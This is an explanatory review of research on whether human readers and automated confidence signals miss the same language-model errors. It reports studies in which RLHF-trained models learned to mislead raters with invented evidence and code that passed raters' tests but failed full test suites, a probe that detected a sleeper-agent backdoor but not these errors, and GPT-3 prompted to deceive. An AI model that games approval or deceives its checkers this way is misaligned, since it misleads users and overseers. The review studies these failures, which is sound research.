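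Under the bell-curve model, if each check accepts 80% of correct answers, semantic entropy (AUC 0.58) would miss 71% of the wrong ones and the probe (AUC 0.94) would miss 9%. If readers accept 78% of wrong answers, the rough estimate from the lay-reader experiment, then by the Fréchet bounds at least 49% of these errors would get past both readers and semantic entropy, and at most 9% would get past both readers and the probe. Readers may well accept more than 78% of misconceptions, which would raise the 49% minimum.

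Cho and colleagues compared P(True) for Qwen2 7B with a simplified probe, which measures whether an answer's activations are closer to the average for right answers or for wrong ones. The probe's advantage over P(True) disappeared on ordinary questions.

| Questions | P(True) | Simplified probe |
|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Science (SciQ) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
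| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The P(True) score of 0.48 for misconceptions and the 0.64 in the earlier table come from separate runs, so the exact figure is uncertain. The paper's abstract also reports that semantic entropy performs as well as probes on ordinary questions, but this comparison covers only P(True).

### How far to trust the probes

The study tested the probes on supplied answers rather than answers the models wrote. Some of the wrong answers may be ones a model would never give, and these could be easy to detect. The study doesn't report separate results for the errors that matter here, which are those the model would give with confidence. Semantic entropy describes a set of sampled answers rather than a supplied answer, so the two methods may not have measured quite the same thing.

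Some evidence suggests that the activations influence what the model writes. When Cho and colleagues pushed Qwen2 7B's activations in the direction the probe associates with correct answers, the model's error rate on its own answers fell only slightly, from 56% to 52%. Pushing the other way raised it to 61%, and pushing in random directions had almost no effect.

Another problem with TruthfulQA is that its true and false answers differ in style. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Lin, Chua and Evans then released a version with two options per question, but *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that six features, including word count, hedging and negation, still separate its true answers from its false ones with an AUC of 0.715. Negation matters most, since it opens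 25% of the true answers but only 6% of the false ones.

A probe trained on such answers can learn the same cues. Cho and colleagues found that length alone gave an AUC of only 0.54, and that their probe still reached 0.93 on paraphrased answers. But a paraphrase may well keep an opening "No", and they don't report a test for negation. Style probably explains part of the probe's lead over semantic entropy (0.94 against 0.715), though the size of the gap suggests that it doesn't explain all of it.

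Probes trained only on TruthfulQA also carried over poorly to other questions. Their average AUCs on the three ordinary sets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model. On a fourth set, HaluEval, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, worse than guessing. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.98 or 0.99, but those scores may have little to do with truth, because the six style features in *Judging by the Cover* reach 0.973 on HaluEval, mainly through answer length.

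When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on three data sets and tested it on a fourth, the average AUC rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five models trained to follow instructions, but stayed at or below 0.56 for the older GPT-2 models. These averages come from ordinary questions, so they don't show whether a probe trained only on such questions would detect misconceptions. A developer would need it to do so if nobody had yet compiled a list of the misconceptions in a field. Training a probe on misconceptions requires labellers who don't share them.

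### The wrong options that students choose

Exam results show more directly whether models and people tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) used 3,202 multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to the humanities. At least 50 students had answered each question, and on average 60.5% of them were right. The models came from the Qwen and Llama families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

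Liu and colleagues measured each model's preferences in two ways. In the letter method, they gave the model the question with all four options and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. In the text method, they gave it only the question and computed the probability it assigned to the wording of each option, averaged over the tokens. They then compared the probabilities for the three wrong options with the students' choices among them.

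| | Letter method | Text method |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between option probability and students' choices | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.13 to 0.18 |
| How often a wrong model chose the students' most popular wrong option | 49% to 59% | 39% to 44% |

A model that picked among the wrong options at random would choose the most popular one 33% of the time. Students who answered wrong are a better comparison. Liu and colleagues also report how popular the models' wrong choices were relative to the most popular wrong option, and these averages imply that students who answered wrong chose that option somewhat more than half the time. Models that saw all the options and answered wrong were therefore about as likely to choose it as those students were.

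The text method tests the imitation mechanism more directly, because it measures the probability the model assigns to the false statement itself. Agreement is weak under this method, perhaps partly because an option's probability also depends on its phrasing, which is unrelated to whether anyone believes it. The letter method gives stronger agreement, perhaps because students also compare the options side by side. But exam writers choose wrong options to be tempting, and a chatbot that answers in its own words isn't given those options.

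Larger models made fewer errors, but a slightly higher share of their errors matched the wrong option most popular with students. Under the letter method, the smallest Qwen model got 1,781 questions wrong and chose that option in 52% of those cases (about 920). The largest got 435 wrong and chose it in 59% (about 260).

The study doesn't report whether the models were more confident in popular wrong answers than in unpopular ones, or whether they failed the questions that most students failed. It therefore gives no joint miss rate, but it shows that when models and students are both wrong, they often make the same mistake.

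### Everyday reasoning

People and models can also share errors that no one would state as a belief. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios with a blank and two possible completions. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The 433 prompts covered 11 kinds of situation, such as turning around or spilling a drink. In some, the task was to choose the outcome of an event, and in others its cause. Each person saw 55 prompts, and people were right 71% of the time on average.

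For the open models, the researchers measured the gap between the logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities) of the right and wrong completions. The study therefore compares people's accuracy with a form of token probability on the same items, which few studies do. Gemma 4 12B matched people best, with a correlation of 0.89 across the 22 combinations of situation and question type.

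For example, if a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, the painting is still to the north. People answered questions like this about nearby objects correctly only 58% of the time, and Gemma favoured the wrong completion by 7.3 logits on average, or odds of about 1,500 to 1. On simple changes of state, such as a cup getting wet when someone pours water into it, people were right 92% of the time and Gemma strongly favoured the right completion. The model's most confident errors were thus in categories that people also found hard, though people still got more than half of the painting questions right.

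Agreement on individual prompts was weaker. Within a category, human accuracy rose by about 8 to 11 percentage points, depending on the question type, for each standard deviation increase in Gemma's preference for the right answer. The average increase across 42 open models was less than three points. Much of the 0.89 therefore reflects kinds of situation that are hard for both people and models, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, rather than specific failures that they share.

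Studdiford and Lupyan wrote further scenarios that differed only in the object. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder. When stew was on the table instead, fewer than 1% said that it would get colder. Across these variants, human accuracy correlated at 0.40 with Gemma's preferences. People also tended to repeat their errors when shown the same prompt again, so carelessness can't explain them all.

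It is less clear whether these are errors. If a story mentions a stew and a stove, a reader may reasonably assume that someone is cooking the stew, even if the story doesn't say so. The researchers acknowledge that the scenarios are somewhat ambiguous. This ambiguity matters less for the question of overlap, because a reader who makes the same assumption as the model will accept its answer whether or not the answer key is fair.

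To find out where the agreement came from, Studdiford and Lupyan switched off some of Gemma's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Switching off the heads that responded most to the particular objects in a scenario reduced the match with people much more than switching off those that responded to its logical structure. This supports the idea that learned associations are a shared cause, at least on the model's side.

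Stronger models shared fewer of people's errors. DeepSeek R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, and both matched people less well because they avoided common human mistakes. DeepSeek R1 also wrote longer reasoning on prompts that people found harder. The length of a model's reasoning might therefore help identify questions that readers struggle with, although the study didn't test this use.

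### Errors that match no existing belief

Many model errors don't match any popular belief. Before reading a model's answer, no reader believed that STARD10 inhibits the mTOR pathway, and few had any belief about the product of 1,241 and 123. Apple's small model invented properties for things that don't exist, and it can't have copied those from a common misconception. Readers may still accept such answers because they can't or don't check them.

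Sampling often catches invented details, as it did for STARD10, because they tend to change from one sample to the next. A sampling check can therefore catch invented details that a reader misses, but both may miss a misconception. The next table illustrates the difference with made-up miss rates for 1,000 wrong answers, assuming that the reader's misses and the check's misses are independent within each row.

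| | Missed by readers | Missed by the signal | Joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 popular misconceptions | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| 900 invented details | 630 | 270 | 189 |
| All 1,000 errors | 720 | 360 | 270 |

Both checks miss 81% of the misconceptions, but the correlation across all errors is only 0.05. Researchers who reported only that overall correlation could easily overlook the misconceptions. Still, 189 of the 270 joint misses are invented details, so shared beliefs need not be the main source of joint misses even where they produce the highest rate. If half of the errors were misconceptions, the correlation would rise to 0.15 and the joint misses to 510.

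Models and people can also endorse different misconceptions. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) tested both on statements about autism. On average, people endorsed significantly fewer myths than the models did. But the models did better on some myths that scientific writing has widely debunked, such as the claim that screen use causes autism. About a fifth of the participants had a close relationship with an autistic person, and may have learned things from experience that the models couldn't learn from text. A reader with such experience could catch an error even when every automated signal indicates that the model is confident.

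### Believing a claim and failing to check it

A reader who accepts a false answer may have believed it already, or may have had no opinion and trusted the model. Researchers can tell these cases apart by asking for the reader's view before showing the answer. In the dermatology experiment, on cases the model got wrong, physicians made 17 more errors after reading its answers than before, so at least 17 errors came from reading the answers rather than from prior beliefs.

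*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) used a similar design with 1,199 people. Participants rated 20 true or false statements, read feedback from an AI system and could then revise their ratings. They also rated their own knowledge of each topic. Deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones and could strengthen belief in false claims. But the researchers had prompted GPT-3 to deceive, so the deceptive explanations weren't mistakes the model made unprompted.

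Sometimes the misconception comes from the user. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated false statements before and after reading a model's reply, which affirmed the statement, challenged it directly or indirectly, or did both. The type of reply affected how far people's ratings moved towards the truth. So a model that repeats or affirms a misconception can leave a reader's belief intact when a direct challenge might have weakened it.

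People can also favour a false answer that they would recognise as false if they checked. In one experiment in *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), 80 participants made 400 choices between a response containing a falsehood and a truthful but uninformative one. They preferred the falsehood 68% of the time. The researchers then asked them whether a sentence from their preferred response was true. Those who had chosen the falsehood judged the sentence correctly 85% of the time, compared with 92% for those who had chosen the truthful response.

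None of these experiments recorded an automated confidence signal for the same statements, so they can't show whether the false claims people believed were also the ones models gave with the most confidence. They do suggest that asking readers to check may be enough when they haven't thought about a claim, but that readers who already believe it need outside evidence and may see no reason to look for any. The one person who took TruthfulQA with a search engine avoided false answers on 94% of the questions, so the evidence is often easy to find for someone who looks.

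## Models trained on human approval

Models learn popular misconceptions from training text written by people. People also shape a model later, when they rate its answers and its developer trains it to earn higher ratings. This step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helps turn a text predictor into a chatbot. It could make errors harder for both people and software to detect, because it rewards answers that persuade raters, whether or not they are right, and changes the probabilities that software uses to estimate the model's confidence.

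### How one reward could affect both checks

In RLHF, people rate a set of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The developer wants correct answers, but raters can only reward what looks correct in the time they have, and the reward model learns their mistakes too.

Most versions include a penalty for moving far from the model's original probabilities. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) therefore describes the training as redistributing probability among answers the model could already give. If r is an answer's reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off is

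new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

Suppose that on each of two questions, a model is equally likely to give the right answer or one particular wrong answer. On the first question, raters find the wrong answer more convincing, and it scores one point higher than the right one. On the second, raters recognize the error, and the wrong answer scores one point lower. Training with β = 0.5 raises the wrong answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.88 on the first question and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.12 on the second.

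Before training, token probability was unrelated to which of the two errors raters would accept. After training, the error they accept has the high probability, and five samples all repeat it 53% of the time. Training on approval could therefore create a correlation between the errors readers miss and those automated signals miss, where none existed before. The size of this effect depends on how often raters prefer wrong answers, because the same formula raises the probability of right answers where raters can recognise them.

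### The same questions before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's output before and after the model was trained on human approval.

In the reading task, Llama 2 7B got a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. It had to choose one and argue for it. The team trained it separately with two reward models, one that had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments and a more general one that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots.

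In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote Python programs for contest problems. The team had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so it imitated raters by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. It chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with 2.4 easy tests on average. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. Raters' verdicts correlated more strongly with the rule (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49).

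For the reading task, the team hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The team paid more for correct verdicts. It had already dismissed ten candidates from each group after a trial, including readers who blindly agreed with the model, so ordinary users might judge less accurately. Raters judged both versions' output on 250 questions per task without knowing which version had produced it.

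| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in outputs accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts by raters | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Change in right outputs accepted (derived) | about −10 points | about +2 points | about 0 |

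Acceptance of wrong outputs rose by 24.1 points in the first column and 18.3 in the last, while the models barely improved at the tasks. The third row covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the rise.

The last row follows from the first two if the share of right outputs stayed the same, at about half in the reading task. It matters because raters who had only become more lenient would also have accepted more right outputs. These raters accepted many more wrong outputs but few or no extra right ones, so they had become worse at telling right from wrong outputs. With the task-specific reward, their judgments were less accurate than chance.

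Raters put at least as much effort into checking the models trained on human approval as into checking the earlier versions. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained programming model (558 seconds, compared with 540 for the earlier version). But the trained reading model's arguments contained more invented evidence that looked relevant, and they consistently supported one answer, while the earlier version's sometimes supported both. One program from the trained programming model passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its code was clearer and its error was easy to find.

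Wen and colleagues also trained versions with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the errors so convincing.

### A probe that never saw a wrong answer

The team then tried to detect the faulty programs with a probe. They adapted a method that had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. The method needs only two training examples, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". The difference between the model's activations on the two examples gives a direction, and the probe scores a program by how far the model's activations on it lie along that direction.

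This kind of probe had an AUC of 0.993 on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained to please raters, even after Wen and colleagues added a small neural network and kept the best result from many settings.

The failure is weak evidence about probes trained on correct and incorrect answers. This probe's two training examples contain no programs and no factual errors, so it could not learn how activations differ when a program is wrong. It may have worked on the sleeper agent because the trigger puts that model into a distinct state, which a probe built from a question about helpfulness happens to detect. A model that writes a faulty program without a trigger may not have such a state.

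Probes trained on labelled answers did far better on repeated errors and misconceptions. They might still fail here if the model has no internal information about whether its program works. The paper doesn't report that test.

The probe test doesn't measure overlap either, because it compared correct programs with incorrect ones rather than comparing the incorrect programs that raters accepted with those they rejected. If the probe is no better than chance, a threshold that accepts 80% of correct programs also accepts 80% of incorrect ones. Raters accepted 47.9% of the incorrect programs, so by the Fréchet bounds between 28% and 48% of them would get past both the raters and the probe. The probe's weakness would produce that much overlap whether or not it shares any blind spot with people. The paper reports no token probabilities or repeated samples for the outputs that people judged.

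### Disputes about the training and the time limits

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut each story to its first 482 tokens during training. GPT-4o judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it couldn't check the answers. Since the model being trained usually couldn't know the answer either, it could increase its reward mainly by sounding better.

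When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They don't report what probability the model gave that letter. If it was high, a check based on token probability would have accepted nearly all of the model's errors.

They next gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 8B and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompts must also have made a difference. The rerun covered only the general reward, and nobody judged its outputs, so the 28% of answers that were still wrong could be more convincing than the errors the model made before training.

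The programming result is harder to dismiss. The study's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But in the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

That version also includes a reply from Wen's team, who say that many companies cut long inputs because they lack the computing power of the largest labs. They add that they withheld the story deliberately, because real raters with limited time can't check every answer against a long text either. The critics object that the paper mentions neither choice and presents its training as standard practice.

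The critics are right on that point, and the size of the effect in the reading task is a poor guide to how commercial chatbots behave. The human results still show what can happen when the reward doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Developers face that situation whenever a task is too long or too specialised for their raters, and users most need a second check on those tasks.

The time limits raise a similar problem. An ordinary reader needs around a quarter of an hour to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, so raters with three minutes relied heavily on the model's argument and quotations. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the raters' skill. They say that three to ten minutes is a decent amount of time, and that people who rate chatbots online may spend only a minute. With more time, raters would probably accept fewer wrong answers from both versions of the model,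 but the experiment can't show whether this would eliminate the difference between them.

### Fewer refusals and more wrong answers

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied a broader set of models but did not control how developers had trained most of them. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting text. Software classified about 4.2 million answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant answers include refusals and text that doesn't answer the question.

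Larger models and models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, but often gave wrong answers instead. GPT-4 avoided almost no questions. In nine pairs of models with the same original training, the models that were also trained to follow instructions likewise avoided fewer questions and made more errors. But the models without this extra training often "avoided" a question by producing irrelevant text, so only part of the drop in avoidance was a loss of honest refusals.

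When a model refuses a question, readers have no error to catch, so they can accept more wrong answers from a model that refuses less often, even if its errors are no more convincing. Suppose a model can't correctly answer 100 questions, and readers accept 30% of its wrong answers. If it refuses 60 of the questions and answers the other 40, readers accept 12 wrong answers. If it refuses only 10, they accept 27.

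Zhou and colleagues tested whether people could catch the errors by asking participants, mostly non-experts, to label outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or say they were unsure. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* reports that people typically mistook between 10% and 40% of wrong outputs for correct ones. This is well below the 78% estimated for lay readers of exam answers, probably because anyone can check an anagram or an easy sum, and because participants marked some doubtful cases as "unsure".

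The study plots these mistakes against difficulty, measured as the percentage of people expected to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and naming the largest city within 98 km of Altea in Spain scores 93. The models and the people checking them both made few mistakes only on easy sums and on anagrams across a wider range of difficulty. On the other tasks, one or both made more mistakes even when the questions were easy.

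Models made more errors on hard questions. People could tell that these questions were hard, but they didn't reject more answers to compensate. For example, if people accept 30% of wrong answers at every difficulty level, and a model is wrong on 20% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones, people will miss 6 errors per 100 easy answers and 24 per 100 hard ones. A confidence score that fell as questions got harder would help most on the hard ones, but the study recorded no automated confidence signal.

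Models with instruction training were more likely to stay correct, or stay incorrect, across 15 different wordings of the same request. A check that looks for answers changing from right to wrong when the request is reworded would therefore flag fewer answers from these models.

One remedy is to restore refusals when the model's confidence is low. Moros-Daval (2025), in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, replaces answers below a confidence threshold with "I don't know" and examines the effect at each level of difficulty. Readers of such a system would see only the errors above the threshold, so their usual miss rate would be a poor guide to how often they miss these errors.

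All of these models are now old. In an online document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures from models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they selected the examples and didn't use human raters, and newer models have replaced those too. The more recent DeepSeek R1 experiment used human raters but didn't include a version of R1 without training on approval, so it can't show what that training contributed. Nobody seems to have published a test with human raters that compares a current model before and after training on approval.

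### What post-training does to token probabilities

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* provides more recent evidence of the effect on automated signals. It compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that have gone through post-training, the stage that includes instruction training and usually RLHF. It tests six pairs of models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on multiple-choice exam questions.

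The measure is expected calibration error. It sorts answers into ten groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that is 90% confident and right 70% of the time in every group would score about 0.2. These are averages over the six pairs:

| Signal | Base model | Post-trained model in chat format |
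|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated confidence (percentage) | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, while all three signals became less well calibrated. The first row isn't directly comparable with the others because, for those, the researchers asked about every option in turn. Post-training itself caused most of the loss of calibration in token probabilities, and the chat format added a little. In each family, the larger model's calibration worsened less. Calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B. Gemma was wrong on 42% of the questions, so an error that large means it gave nearly every answer, right or wrong, a probability close to 1.

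The paper cites two possible causes from earlier work. Reward models often give confident responses higher scores whether or not they are correct, and optimising for human preference can concentrate probability on one answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores reward guessing.

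A signal's calibration can get worse without lowering its AUC. Suppose post-training in effect squares the probabilities of two options and rescales them to sum to 1. An answer with a probability of 0.8 moves to 0.94, and one with 0.6 moves to 0.69. Their order is the same, so the AUC doesn't change, but the first answer now passes a fixed threshold of 0.9. If that answer is wrong, the signal misses an error it used to catch, and the pair of checks may now miss it too.

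An operator can repair this kind of damage by choosing a new threshold or by temperature scaling, which *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes as a widely used fix. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled answers. But no single constant can undo a change that raises persuasive wrong answers above right ones, as in the example with two questions.

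The six-pair comparison reports no AUCs, so it can't show how much of the damage is of this second kind. Some of the ranking survives post-training, since GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were both post-trained and their token probabilities still did better than the lay readers.

Checks that compare repeated samples can also become less reliable, because a model that puts more of its probability on one answer repeats it more often. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), the entropy of the first token fell steadily during training. The prompts included open-ended requests such as describing a scene, so the result doesn't show that wrong answers in particular became more repetitive. It fits the earlier finding that instruction training led a Mistral model to make more high-certainty errors.

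Post-training can also improve calibration, depending on what it rewards. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) replaces human ratings with a reward based on how much more probable the model's preferred answer tokens are than the alternatives. This improved calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without lowering accuracy.
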